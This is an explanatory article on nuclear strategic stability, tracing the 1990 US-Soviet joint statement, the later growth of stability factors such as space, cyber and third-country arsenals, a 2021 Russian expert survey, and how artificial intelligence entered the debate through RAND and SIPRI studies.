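# Artificial intelligence and the factors of nuclear strategic stability since 1990

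## What strategic stability means and what was agreed in 1990

Strategic stability is a relationship between nuclear powers in which neither has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike. American analysts developed the idea in the 1950s, and it later became the main standard for judging nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow. On 1 June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement on what supports it. Governments and analysts have since named many other stability factors, meaning weapons, technologies or political conditions that raise or lower the incentive to strike first, and they added artificial intelligence (AI) in the late 2010s. Most of these factors matter because they change how much of a country's nuclear force could still hit back after an attack.

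### First strike and second strike

A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war. Strategists worry most about counterforce, an attack on the opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, because an effective enough counterforce attack would leave the opponent with little to fire back. A second strike is the attacked country's nuclear retaliation. A country has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate this way after absorbing an attack, which depends on survivability, the likelihood that its forces escape destruction in a first strike. When both sides have this capability, each can destroy the other's society no matter who fires first, a condition analysts call mutual vulnerability.

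By 1946, two American writers had described both parts of the problem of strategic stability, according to Michael Gerson's chapter in *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013), a collection of essays from the US Army War College. Bernard Brodie thought that atomic bombs mainly threatened cities, and that the ability to retaliate in kind would prevent war. William Borden expected a duel between air bases, which a country could win by destroying the enemy's atomic forces in a surprise attack. In 1959 Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the research institute RAND, wrote that if both sides were vulnerable to such an attack, they would be like gunfighters in a Western, whose only reasonable hope of living is to shoot first.

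The economist Thomas Schelling turned this into a theory. He argued that fear alone could start a nuclear war, since each side might attack only because it expected the other to. He called the situation stable when neither side could use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. Oddly, this means that weapons that can only hit cities are good for stability, while those that can destroy the opponent's missiles are bad for it. It also gives each side an interest in the safety of the other's forces. Schelling recalls in Colby and Gerson that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the 1960s, told senators he was pleased to see the Soviets building forces that could survive an attack.

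This reasoning relied on American analysts' assumption that Soviet leaders would respond to vulnerability as Americans would. Gerson notes that the analysts had little or no evidence for it. Critics later pointed to signs that Moscow never accepted mutual vulnerability as a goal and planned to fight a nuclear war if one came. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, replies in Colby and Gerson that this made stability more important, because a government that intends to pre-empt an attack will strike first if it believes one is coming.

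### Crisis stability and arms race stability

Analysts usually define strategic stability as crisis stability, the absence of pressure to strike first during a crisis, together with arms race stability, the absence of incentives to build up nuclear forces. Acton's chapter in Colby and Gerson traces both kinds of instability to a government's fear that its forces would not survive an attack. Within minutes or days, a government with that fear can fire its weapons or put them on alert. China's defence minister ordered an alert in October 1969 because he feared a Soviet nuclear attack. Over months, a government can move the weapons it has, and over years it can build more. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev moved missiles to Cuba partly because he learned in early 1962 that the United States had studied a first-strike plan the summer before.

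An old objection is that wars start over politics, and that the features of missile forces explain little about them. Acton accepts that wars start over politics. He claims only that if relations have already broken down for some other reason, neither side should feel pushed to fire first out of fear that the other is about to. Other strategists, mostly American, think some instability is useful because an opponent that fears a disarming strike will take fewer risks to begin with. They think this benefit outweighs the added danger that the opponent fires early. This trade-off is easier to see when "strategic stability" keeps its narrow meaning. Officials often use the term much more loosely, to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear states or even peaceful relations in general.

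### The joint statement of 1 June 1990

Presidents George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Washington in 1990, while their negotiators were finishing the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). In a joint statement on the talks that would follow the treaty, they committed their countries to seek agreements that would improve survivability, "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and put in place an "appropriate relationship" between strategic offence and defence (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990).

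The aim on offence and defence used the word "appropriate", which both sides could accept although they still disagreed about missile defence. Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation, recalls in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that negotiators repeated the same arguments at every meeting on defence and space and made no progress.

The measures on offensive weapons were more concrete. The two governments agreed to reduce the concentration of warheads on missiles and bombers and to give priority to highly survivable systems. They singled out intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) with several warheads that can each hit a separate target (MIRVs), and heavy missiles, which only the Soviet Union had. According to Nazarkin, the Soviet Union had deployed 308 missiles of the type NATO called the SS-18, each with ten warheads of 500 to 550 kilotons.

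To make their forces more predictable, each side would tell the other at the start of every year, for as long as START lasted, how it planned to change the number of its strategic offensive arms by the year's end. The governments also promised further confidence-building measures to lower the risk of nuclear war through "accident, miscalculation, terrorism, or unexpected technological breakthrough". They called on other states to help, above all by preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

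A companion statement issued the same day, also published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990), gave the agreed terms of START. Each country could keep at most 1,600 deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, with at most 6,000 warheads attributed to them. Heavy missiles would fall to 154, carrying 1,540 warheads. The stated purpose was to make a first strike "less plausible". The actual number of warheads could exceed 6,000, because a bomber loaded with gravity bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead however many it carried. The terms did not restrict long-range non-nuclear cruise missiles on aircraft, provided inspectors could tell them apart from nuclear ones.

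The joint statement does not explicitly define strategic stability, so readers have taken a definition from its aims. *What Factors Affect Strategic Stability?* (Savelyev and Alexandria, 2022) defines it as a balance of strategic nuclear forces that rules out incentives for either party to strike first, and adds that the parties never specified what those incentives were. Most experts inferred that the main one would be the ability to disarm the opponent in a single attack. On that reading, the only stability factors were offensive weapons, missile defence, air defence and the means of hunting submarines.

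The text does not mention prompt conventional strike, cyber attack or AI. Its closest references are to the "development of new technologies", in the passage on offence and defence, and to technological breakthroughs, in a clause that has some bearing on whether AI counts as a factor. Neither passage names or limits a specific technology.

### Why several warheads on one missile weaken stability

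A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows why multiple warheads drew attention. Suppose that one attacking warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a missile in its silo, the hardened underground shaft from which it launches. If two warheads are aimed at the same silo, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%, so they have a 96% chance of destroying the missile. An attacker that sends 200 warheads against 100 silos, two per silo, can expect to destroy about 96 missiles. The value of destroying them depends on how many warheads each missile carries.

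| Force under attack | Attacking warheads | Missiles destroyed | Warheads destroyed | Warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles with ten warheads each | 200 | 96 | 960 | 40 |
| 100 missiles with one warhead each | 200 | 96 | 96 | 4 |
| 1,000 missiles with one warhead each | 200 | 96 | 96 | 904 |

An attacker destroys 4.8 warheads for each one it uses against ten-warhead missiles, but only about half a warhead for each one it uses against single-warhead missiles. In the second case it uses up its own warheads faster than it destroys the defender's. The fairest comparison is between the top and bottom rows, because the defender starts with 1,000 warheads in both. Destroying the same share of that force would take 2,000 attacking warheads if it were spread over 1,000 silos.

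The attacker also gains from multiple warheads, because it needs only 20 ten-warhead missiles for the whole attack. If both countries rely on such missiles, both have powerful weapons that they will lose unless they fire them early. The SS-18 was worrying both as a weapon for such an attack and as a target of one.

By the same calculation, START's halving of the SS-18 force did not by itself make a first strike on it less tempting. At two warheads per silo, 616 warheads would destroy about 2,960 of the 3,080 on the original force. After the cut to 154 missiles, 308 warheads would destroy about 1,480 of 1,540, so the attacker would still destroy about 4.8 warheads for each one used. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) had reached a similar conclusion about superpower forces as a whole. It found that reductions alone do little for stability and may even harm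 it, because the types of weapon and how they are based matter more than the total.

The 96% figure holds only if the two warheads fail independently. A shared fault, such as an error in the silo's recorded position, would make both fail, so a cautious planner would expect a lower figure.

### A formula for retaliation

Silos are only part of a nuclear force, and destroying weapons on the ground is only one way to prevent retaliation. A short formula brings the other ways in:

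R = N × s × c × (1 − d)

R is the number of warheads that a country could expect to land on its attacker in a second strike.

- N is the number of warheads the country holds before the attack. Treaties cap it and build-ups raise it.
- s is the share that survives the attack. Accurate nuclear missiles lower it. So could prompt conventional strike, meaning non-nuclear weapons meant to hit distant targets within about an hour, and so could better ways of finding ballistic missile submarines or mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry and fire missiles and move to avoid being found.
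- c is the chance that the launch order arrives. Cyber attack could lower it by damaging nuclear command and control: the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a government learns of an attack, decides on a response and orders a launch.
- d is the share of launched warheads that the attacker's defences intercept. Missile defence raises it.

Suppose a country has 1,500 warheads, of which 40% would survive, with a 90% chance that the order gets through and a defence that stops 10%. Then R is 1,500 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 486. If each term gets moderately worse, with 20% surviving, a 70% chance for the order and 30% intercepted, R falls to 147. That is less than a third of the original figure, though no single change came close to disarming the country. Analysts can therefore underestimate a new technology if they consider its effect on only one term.

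R is an average, so it doesn't show the risk that the launch order fails completely and no warheads are launched. In the better case above, there is a nine-in-ten chance that 540 warheads arrive and a one-in-ten chance that none do. The terms also affect one another. A defence able to stop 50 warheads would stop only a twelfth of a salvo of 600 but half of a salvo of 100, so missile defence matters most after a successful first strike.

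The formula also does not show how large R has to be. That depends on what the attacker would find unacceptable and on the attacker's own estimate of R, which may be wrong. In the late 1950s the US Navy argued that a small number of warheads would be enough if they were safe from surprise attack. This argument served the Navy's interests, since it was about to put missiles on submarines.

At RAND, Glenn Kent and David Thaler set out a more formal method for judging strategic forces in *First-Strike Stability* (1989). They asked whether either leader would see the other as under pressure to strike first, and whether either would gain by striking first to avoid the worse outcome of being struck first. In a sequel on missile defence, *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990), they judged the superpower balance to be robust at the time by this test.

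### Mistakes and time pressure

All such calculations leave out error and haste. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained about armed American bombers flying over the Arctic. He said that meteors and electronic disturbances produced images on Soviet radars too. If Soviet bombers took off in response to such images, he said, each side's crews would see the other coming and conclude that war had begun. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, described the same danger a year later in a memorandum (quoted by Gerson in Colby and Gerson). Leaders with vulnerable missiles and an uncertain warning could wait and perhaps lose the missiles, or launch on false information and start the war themselves.

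A country can try to avoid losing its missiles by adopting launch on warning, which means firing them on evidence of an incoming attack, before the attack lands. This raises s because the silos are empty when the warheads arrive, but it leaves leaders only minutes to judge the sensor data. Sending out bombers and mobile launchers in a crisis would also raise s, and the formula would again leave out the risks. Acton, in Colby and Gerson, accepts that this helps forces survive, but warns that it can look like preparation for an attack and can make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

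Acton blames the narrowness of the Cold War models partly on convenience. Analysts could quantify silo hardness and missile accuracy, but not emotion, bad advice or misperception. A few people tried to account for these factors. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, argued that leaders might strike first out of desperation and fatalism more than calculation. A high R on both sides is therefore necessary for crisis stability but not enough to guarantee it. The formula leaves out much of the good or harm done by early warning systems and by the advice a leader receives in the minutes after a warning.

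### What became of the promised talks

The two presidents signed START, later known as START I, on 31 July 1991. START II followed in 1993 and would have carried out the main idea of the joint statement by eliminating all ICBMs with multiple warheads, but it never took effect, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had tightly limited missile defences since 1972, and Russia withdrew from START II the same year. Moscow had reserved the right to leave START I if the United States left the ABM Treaty, but did not do so, Nazarkin notes. START I ran until 2009. New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine later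 disrupted them further. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty's end, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had given no formal answer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. No binding limit on the two largest arsenals replaced it. Washington said it wanted a better treaty, and China refused to join disarmament negotiations at that stage. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable for it and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

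## How the list of factors grew after 1990

Experts drew four stability factors from the 1990 joint statement: strategic offensive weapons, missile defence, air defence and antisubmarine defence. All four directly affect terms in the retaliation formula, R = N × s × c × (1 − d). When two Russian researchers asked experts for their own lists in December 2021, the experts named about twenty factors in total. One expert mentioned antisubmarine defence and nobody mentioned air defence.

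In *Strategic Stability: Dynamics and Factors of Transformation*, Konstantin Bogdanov (2023) explains why the list had to grow. Bogdanov separates the principle of strategic stability, that nuclear deterrence should hold in any realistic scenario, from the working versions that negotiators use to compare forces and write treaties. Because the principle alone gives negotiators no practical guidance, each period needs its own working version, built around the most dangerous trends of the time. The 1990 statement was the version for the late 1980s, and Bogdanov finds that factors it left out have since appeared in military technology, strategy and politics.

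In *Limiting Nuclear Arms in Russian–American Strategic Relations*, a Moscow State University thesis, Alexandria (2023) writes that most of the new weapons entered the discussion after New START was signed in 2010, and that the basic principles have hardly changed since the late 1960s.

### The additions

In the preamble to New START, signed in 2010, the United States and Russia acknowledged that ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles with conventional warheads affect strategic stability. A country that can hit silos or command posts with precise non-nuclear weapons could begin a disarming attack without being the first to use nuclear weapons, which might make the attack easier to order. Its opponent would then have a reason to launch its nuclear weapons early, while the war still looked conventional.

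PIR Center's *Chapter 2. Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 review of arms control from a Moscow research institute, describes Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian heavy bombers, their airfields and early-warning radars. Conventional weapons can evidently reach strategic forces, but the attacks did not lead to nuclear use. The review concludes that total destruction by non-nuclear means is hard and takes a lot of time and munitions. This is mildly reassuring, although a drone campaign spread over months is weak evidence about a sudden disarming strike.

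Hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, usually come under the same heading. An attacker could use them to destroy missiles on the ground, which lowers s, but a country that retaliates with them gets more warheads past the defence, which lowers d. Stefanovich (2025) argues in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* that for this sort of reason nobody can label a new technology as strictly stabilising or destabilising. Stefanovich judges Russia's hypersonic weapons to have been mostly stabilising so far, and the American pursuit of advantage in them to be potentially very destabilising. An American analyst could easily reverse the two judgements, so including a factor on the list does not establish whether it stabilises or destabilises.

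Space was on the agenda in 1990, when the joint statement promised talks on both nuclear and space arms. The ABM Treaty also banned missile interceptors in orbit until the treaty ended. Such interceptors would raise d. A government that loses its warning or communications satellites to an attack may conclude that a nuclear attack has begun. Stefanovich sees some room for agreement on space because the powers competing there also depend on it most.

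Cyber weapons joined the list later. Karasev (2020) writes in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* that by 2020 many experts wanted a proper account of how information technology affects stability. A government that suspects its launch order may not get through later in a crisis has an incentive to strike first, while the network still works.

Non-strategic nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are intended mainly for regional or battlefield use, existed long before they became a concern for stability. According to Alexandria, the two countries cut theirs unilaterally and without verification. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, ended on 2 August 2019. Some non-strategic weapons would be close to the fighting in a conventional war, so commanders might feel pressure to use them before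 losing them. Even one limited strike could persuade the other side that a larger one was coming and that it should strike first.

Soviet negotiators had complained about the arsenals of third countries, then chiefly Britain and France, since strategic arms talks began in the late 1960s. They never got a satisfactory answer, and the problem grew as the two largest arsenals shrank. Alexandria reports that in July 2010, during parliamentary hearings on New START, the Russian general Alexander Burutin said both sides would soon be unable to ignore the forces of other nuclear powers. The formula shows why these forces matter. The country in the earlier example could land 486 warheads on its attacker. If it has to hold back half of them to deter a second opponent, only 243 remain for the first, although neither opponent has built anything new. Two opponents acting together could also aim more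 warheads at its silos.

Political conflict doesn't change any term in the formula, but it makes leaders more likely to consider a first strike and to read an ambiguous warning as an attack. In 2022 Alexei Arbatov wrote in the Russian International Affairs Council's *The Ukrainian Crisis and Strategic Stability* that the war in Ukraine had again brought the powers closer to the line they almost crossed in the Cuban Missile Crisis. On Acton's view of stability, political conflict is better described as the setting in which the other factors matter.

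### What governments have put on their lists

In official documents, governments have added factors selectively, mostly naming their opponents' weapons. The New START preamble is unusual because both sides had to agree on it. In it, they addressed conventionally armed missiles and recognised a link between offensive and defensive arms that would become more important as arsenals shrank. Moscow could cite the statement about this link, and Washington could cite the one that followed, that the defences of 2010 did not undermine either side's offensive forces.

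Russia and China have gone much further in their joint statements. In June 2016 Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping objected to treating strategic stability as a purely military question about nuclear weapons. They included restraint in the use of force among its conditions, and criticised long-range precision weapons and American missile defences in Europe and Asia. They signed another statement on the subject in June 2019, and in May 2025 they criticised Golden Dome, the large missile defence system planned by the United States. These statements contradict Savelyev and Alexandria's 2022 claim that China does not use the term "strategic stability", at least officially.

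Russia's principles of nuclear deterrence, which Putin approved on 19 November 2024, list threats rather than stability factors. According to Stefanovich, the new technological threats include drones, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and space-based anti-satellite weapons. For negotiations, Russian diplomats have proposed a "security equation" that would cover every weapon able to perform strategic tasks, whether nuclear or conventional, offensive or defensive. In October 2025 Putin described a scope for future talks that, in PIR Center's summary, covers traditional and novel strategic arms, missiles of the ranges that the INF Treaty had banned, nuclear-powered attack submarines, tactical nuclear weapons, and the arsenals of all nuclear states. The inclusion of tactical weapons is notable because Moscow had refused in 2020 to link them to the extension of New START.

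American posture reviews also focus on the other side's forces. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review drew attention to Russia's large stock of non-strategic nuclear weapons and to the danger of non-nuclear attacks on American nuclear forces and their command and warning systems. The 2022 review added a prediction that by the 2030s the United States would for the first time face two major nuclear powers as potential adversaries.

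Such lists can contribute to an arms race. Stefanovich recounts that in 2018 Putin cited unlimited American missile defence to justify Russia's new nuclear delivery systems, and that the United States then cited those systems to justify developing its own arsenal.

Washington and Moscow disagree most deeply over which factors a treaty should limit. According to Alexandria, the United States mainly wants controls on all nuclear warheads, including China's, while Russia mainly wants limits on American missile defence. Each also wants to count the other's partners. In 2020 the Trump administration made China's participation a condition for extending New START, but the Biden administration dropped the condition and extended the treaty in 2021. Russia had once favoured talks among all the nuclear powers, but in November 2019 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the demand for China's participation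 openly provocative. Russia still insists on counting Britain and France, and both countries refuse.

China's main objection has been the gap between its arsenal and those of the United States and Russia. Alexandria put the American and Russian arsenals at up to twenty times or more the size of each of the other three recognised nuclear powers' arsenals, and argued that China would find inspections especially hard to accept. The objection about numbers is weakening, since PIR Center describes China as rapidly catching up. The objection to inspections does not depend on the size of the gap, since a country with fewer weapons has more to lose by revealing where they are.

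### Narrow and broad senses of the term

Some of the disagreement is about what "strategic stability" means. In the narrow sense, a factor belongs on the list only if it affects the incentive to launch a nuclear first strike. Savelyev (2023) takes the strictest view in *Nuclear Deterrence, Strategic Stability, Missile Defense*, where he argues that the concept derives from nuclear deterrence and applies only to military-strategic relations between Russia and the United States. On that view, even China's arsenal matters only through its effect on those two countries.

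Other writers define strategic stability by the risk of war. Stefanovich, in *Strategic Stability at 30+ Years* (2021), uses the term for relations in which a large-scale armed conflict between great powers is as unlikely as possible, but also for the concrete state of their strategic forces. Nadibaidze and Miotto, in *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability* (2023), also define it broadly, as the absence of incentives for armed conflict between nuclear powers. In 2019 Russia's foreign ministry supported a report by Sergei Karaganov and Dmitry Suslov, *A New Understanding and Ways to Strengthen Multilateral Strategic Stability*, whose title extends the idea beyond two countries.

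The broad sense covers almost anything that could worsen relations between nuclear powers. Savelyev and Alexandria complain that it has made "strategic stability" nearly a synonym for security, and would prefer to call the wider idea the "sustainability of political-military relations". They also note that professionals return to the narrow sense when they negotiate or assess treaties on strategic nuclear weapons.

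PIR Center argues that talks on stability should also aim to prevent any direct armed conflict between nuclear powers, because governments deliberately keep it unclear what would lead them to use nuclear weapons and nobody can fully control escalation. This is a serious argument for the broad sense of stability, but it supports preventing wars more than it supports calling every cause of war a stability factor. A list that includes the state of international institutions does little to help negotiators decide what to limit. However, analysts who use the narrow sense may be tempted to ignore the crises in which leaders would actually have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

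*Strategic Stability at 30+ Years* concludes that nuclear stability can survive the growing number of political and technological factors that affect it, provided that diplomats and researchers find new ways to maintain it.

### A survey of Russian experts

The most detailed count of factors comes from Savelyev and Alexandria's December 2021 survey. They invited 24 Russian specialists in international security, and 20 took part. Eighteen had higher academic degrees, four had been generals, and at least a third had taken part in official arms control negotiations. Each filled in a questionnaire without knowing who else was answering. Savelyev and Alexandria asked them to name the factors that affected strategic stability or would by 2036, to rank them, and to rate the impact of each as weak, moderate or significant in 2022, 2026 and 2036. New START was due to expire in the second of those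 years, and a possible successor in the third.

Nineteen of the 20 experts named factors, usually six or seven each, and the researchers sorted the total of 127 mentions into 20 factors. The other expert named none and thought that any risk of nuclear use came only from accidents combined with technical failures. The figures in the table are numbers of experts out of 20, and the last row includes two answers about Ukraine.

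| Factor | Named it | Ranked it first | Significant in 2022 | Significant by 2026 | Significant by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space weapons | 18 (90%) | 9 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Precision weapons, including prompt strike and hypersonic | 17 (85%) | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Missile defence | 16 (80%) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Cyber weapons | 16 (80%) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Third countries' nuclear weapons | 15 (75%) | 1 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
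| Non-strategic nuclear weapons | 15 (75%) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Growing conflict between leading powers | 8 (40%) | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The experts named space weapons most often and ranked them first most often, but only one thought that their impact was already significant. The respondents pointed out that space weapons as such did not yet exist, so the top ranking reflects what the experts feared for the 2030s. By contrast, fewer than half named political conflict, but most of those who did ranked it first, and all eight rated its current impact as significant.

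The other rankings are less clear-cut. Nine experts ranked third countries' arsenals second. Missile defence, the oldest dispute between Moscow and Washington, got no first places and one second place, and eight experts ranked it fifth. No expert ranked cyber weapons higher than third. Savelyev and Alexandria chose not to calculate average ranks because these would have favoured factors that few experts named but those few ranked near the top.

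Two of the survey's forecasts for 2026 already look wrong. Only one expert expected missile defence to have a significant impact by then. Yet according to PIR Center, Russia's September 2025 offer on New START tied any extension beyond the first year especially to US actions on missile defence and Golden Dome. Only one expert expected Ukraine still to have a significant impact in 2026, but Russia's full-scale invasion began about two months after the survey.

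The experts agreed more about remedies. Of their 113 recommendations, only one was a military response to other countries' actions, and the rest relied on treaties, codes of conduct, unilateral restraint or more openness. The experts had long experience of negotiating, so they might be expected to favour it. Fourteen wanted the powers to deal with space weapons and precision weapons by 2026, and eleven wanted the same for missile defence. Nobody called for a return to the strict limits of the ABM Treaty. Most preferred dialogue on cyber weapons to a binding agreement, and one thought the problem had no solution.

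Savelyev and Alexandria believe that the results generally reflect the opinion of Russia's expert community. A group of 20 people whom the researchers picked by reputation cannot establish that, and it offers no evidence about American or Chinese views. In a group this size, the difference between 90% and 75% is three people. The researchers did not ask what each expert meant by strategic stability, so some probably answered in the narrow sense and others in the broad one. The experts never saw one another's answers, which kept the answers independent but gave the experts no chance to reconsider.

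How the researchers grouped the answers also affected the results. Precision weapons might have scored lower if the researchers had counted prompt strike and hypersonic missiles separately, although only one expert listed those two as categories of their own. The count of first places contains a small error, since it adds up to 20 but only 19 experts named any factors.

Neither the article nor the fuller account of the survey in Alexandria's thesis names artificial intelligence as a factor, but neither lists all 20 factors. The seven in the table account for 105 of the 127 mentions, which leaves 22 for the other thirteen, or fewer than two each on average. Four of those 22 mentions concerned new means of delivering nuclear weapons, and three concerned strategic offensive arms and the treaties on them. Very few of the experts, if any, therefore named AI as a separate factor. Some may have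 had it in mind when they wrote "precision weapons" or "cyber weapons", both of which depend on software, but the questionnaire gave them no reason to say so.

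## How AI joined the list

When the Russian experts filled in their questionnaires in December 2021, researchers elsewhere had been debating AI and nuclear weapons for about four years. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) dates the rise in interest among nuclear scholars to 2017. By its account, the literature was still small in 2020, and much of it was Western in outlook and rather abstract.

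### Old ambitions and new software

Military ambitions for AI were older. In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to target the Soviet Union's mobile launchers. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes the plan to have expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans for B-2 bomber crews to carry out. The aim was to lower s, the share of Soviet weapons that would survive an attack. Yet the 1990 joint statement did not mention AI, perhaps because the techniques of that period rarely worked well outside the laboratory.

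In the 2010s neural networks with many layers became good at recognising images and other patterns. Geist and Lohn write that armed forces had for decades wanted automatic target recognition and sensor vehicles that steer themselves, and that even modest progress with existing methods might now provide them.

In 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to offset rivals' growing strength with better technology. His deputy, Robert Work, later named its five technical areas, which Karasev lists as learning machines, joint decision-making by people and machines, machines that assist soldiers, teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and networked autonomous weapons together with high-speed projectiles. None was specifically nuclear, but a country worried about non-nuclear attacks on its missiles had reason to pay attention to the last.

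Other governments followed. China adopted a national AI plan in July 2017, and two months later Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. By early 2018, at least 17 countries had published an AI strategy or made a major AI policy announcement.

### The RAND workshops of 2017

RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear risk by 2040. Each had 15 to 19 participants from nuclear policy, AI research, government and industry.

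At the first meeting, in Santa Monica, the organisers described possible futures and asked participants which uses of AI would interest the nuclear powers in each. In one, New START collapses and Russia gains a large lead in strategic weapons by the early 2030s. In another, Pakistan stops an Indian invasion with tactical nuclear weapons. Because procurement is slow, participants assumed that future weapons would resemble those already in development, but that AI could improve much faster. They seemed to agree that adding advanced AI to such weapons would probably be destabilising in a standoff.

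The second workshop, in San Francisco, considered whether AI could let a country track and target its opponent's retaliatory forces. A group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that it could. The doubters were in a group that included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to make fakes that another cannot detect. They argued that nearly all learning systems can be fooled in this way, so a country could use similar tricks to hide its launchers. At the third workshop, near Washington, officials discussing how to defeat such a tracking system suggested attacking its sensors and communications rather than the AI.

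Geist and Lohn sort the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance were too hard even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" expected even barely working algorithms to frighten opponents, and thought they might fail in use. "Subversionists" focused on an opponent's ability to deceive or corrupt an AI system, which could be dangerous or could reassure a country that its forces would stay hidden. Participants generally accepted that advanced AI could severely damage strategic stability, but disagreed about how and why, even within each profession.

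The study's most influential idea is that beliefs about AI matter at least as much as what it can do. A tracking system is destabilising once the opponent thinks it works. Geist and Lohn suggest that a nearly effective system could be more dangerous than a finished one, presumably because the opponent still has time to react. In the retaliation formula, R may stay the same while both sides' estimates of it fall.

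Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the workshops were a biased sample of expert opinion. The AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than their colleagues, so the complacent view may have been under-represented. The study also defines strategic stability broadly, as the lack of a significant incentive for provocative behaviour, so some of what participants called destabilising would not amount to an incentive for a nuclear first strike.

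### The SIPRI project of 2018 to 2020

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) then studied the question region by region in a two-year project funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. It held workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, and a fourth in New York for all regions. It published a volume of essays on each of the three regions. Boulanin and colleagues wrote the final report in June 2020, using strategic stability in the narrow sense of crisis stability plus arms race stability. They expected the effects of AI to vary with the size of arsenals, the pace at which countries adopt technology and the gap between rivals.

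The country review covers the eight declared nuclear powers but omits Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. It draws on open sources to identify uses of AI in early warning, command, strike and related fields. All eight governments had made AI a priority. The United States had the most detailed military plans, and China and Russia measured theirs against the American ones. Britain and France had only begun to set out military plans, India put civilian uses first, and Pakistan had announced little beyond general goals.

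Six of the eight had published documents showing that they aimed to compete as great powers in AI, but none of the documents clearly connected AI with nuclear deterrence. The evidence on North Korea came largely from university papers on subjects such as detecting network intruders and guiding mobile robots. The review therefore shows more about what governments had published by 2020 than about what their nuclear forces were using.

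Boulanin and colleagues describe five uses of AI that could stabilise relations between nuclear powers. They also identified four uses, drawn from the literature and the workshops, that could destabilise those relations. The last column of the table relates each use to the retaliation formula, R = N × s × c × (1 − d).

| Use of AI | Possible effect | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Faster and more reliable early warning and reconnaissance | Stabilising | Mostly outside it |
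| Protecting and maintaining nuclear weapons and command systems | Stabilising | Raises s and c |
| Delivery systems that are harder to destroy, such as hypersonic weapons and unmanned submarines | Stabilising | Raises s, lowers d |
| Simulations and wargames that prepare leaders for a crisis | Stabilising | Outside it |
| Monitoring and verifying arms control | Stabilising | Helps to cap N |
| Remote sensing that finds ballistic missile submarines | Destabilising | Lowers s |
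| Non-nuclear strikes on nuclear forces, including cyber attacks | Destabilising | Lowers s or c |
| Missile defence, and defences that keep an enemy's ships and aircraft out of a region | Destabilising | Raises d |
| Autonomous vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons | Destabilising | Raises s for the owner; loss of control is outside it |

Some technologies are on both lists. Software that gives a government clearer information about a possible attack could also help it find the other side's mobile launchers. A country that owns an unmanned submarine with a nuclear warhead sees it as a survivable delivery system, while other countries see it as an autonomous nuclear weapon.

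Boulanin and colleagues argue that the effect of AI on stability depends on which country has it. A dominant power that improves its forces with AI may weaken a smaller rival's ability to retaliate, but a weaker power may use AI to restore mutual vulnerability. Their main example of the latter is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead. American military leaders have repeatedly rejected arming autonomous vehicles with nuclear weapons. Russia may accept the risks because it feels less secure against American conventional forces and missile defences.

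Horowitz (2026) says more generally that the more confident nuclear powers are in their second-strike capabilities, the less likely they seem to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. If so, AI can lower R, and a country that believes its R is low is also more likely to use AI recklessly.

The argument about missile defence is less familiar. Boulanin and colleagues worry that if one side's defences improve, the other may turn to low-yield nuclear weapons because it doubts that its conventional forces can get through. A large and safe retaliatory force would not remove this incentive for limited nuclear use.

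Boulanin and colleagues also expected governments to react before any of these systems worked. A government that fears for its deterrent could join an AI race, modernise its arsenal, change its doctrine, put weapons on higher alert or automate its launch policy. Some of these responses could harm crisis stability more than the technology that provoked them. They did not think AI alone would lead to nuclear use, and considered political tension and poor communication at least as important.

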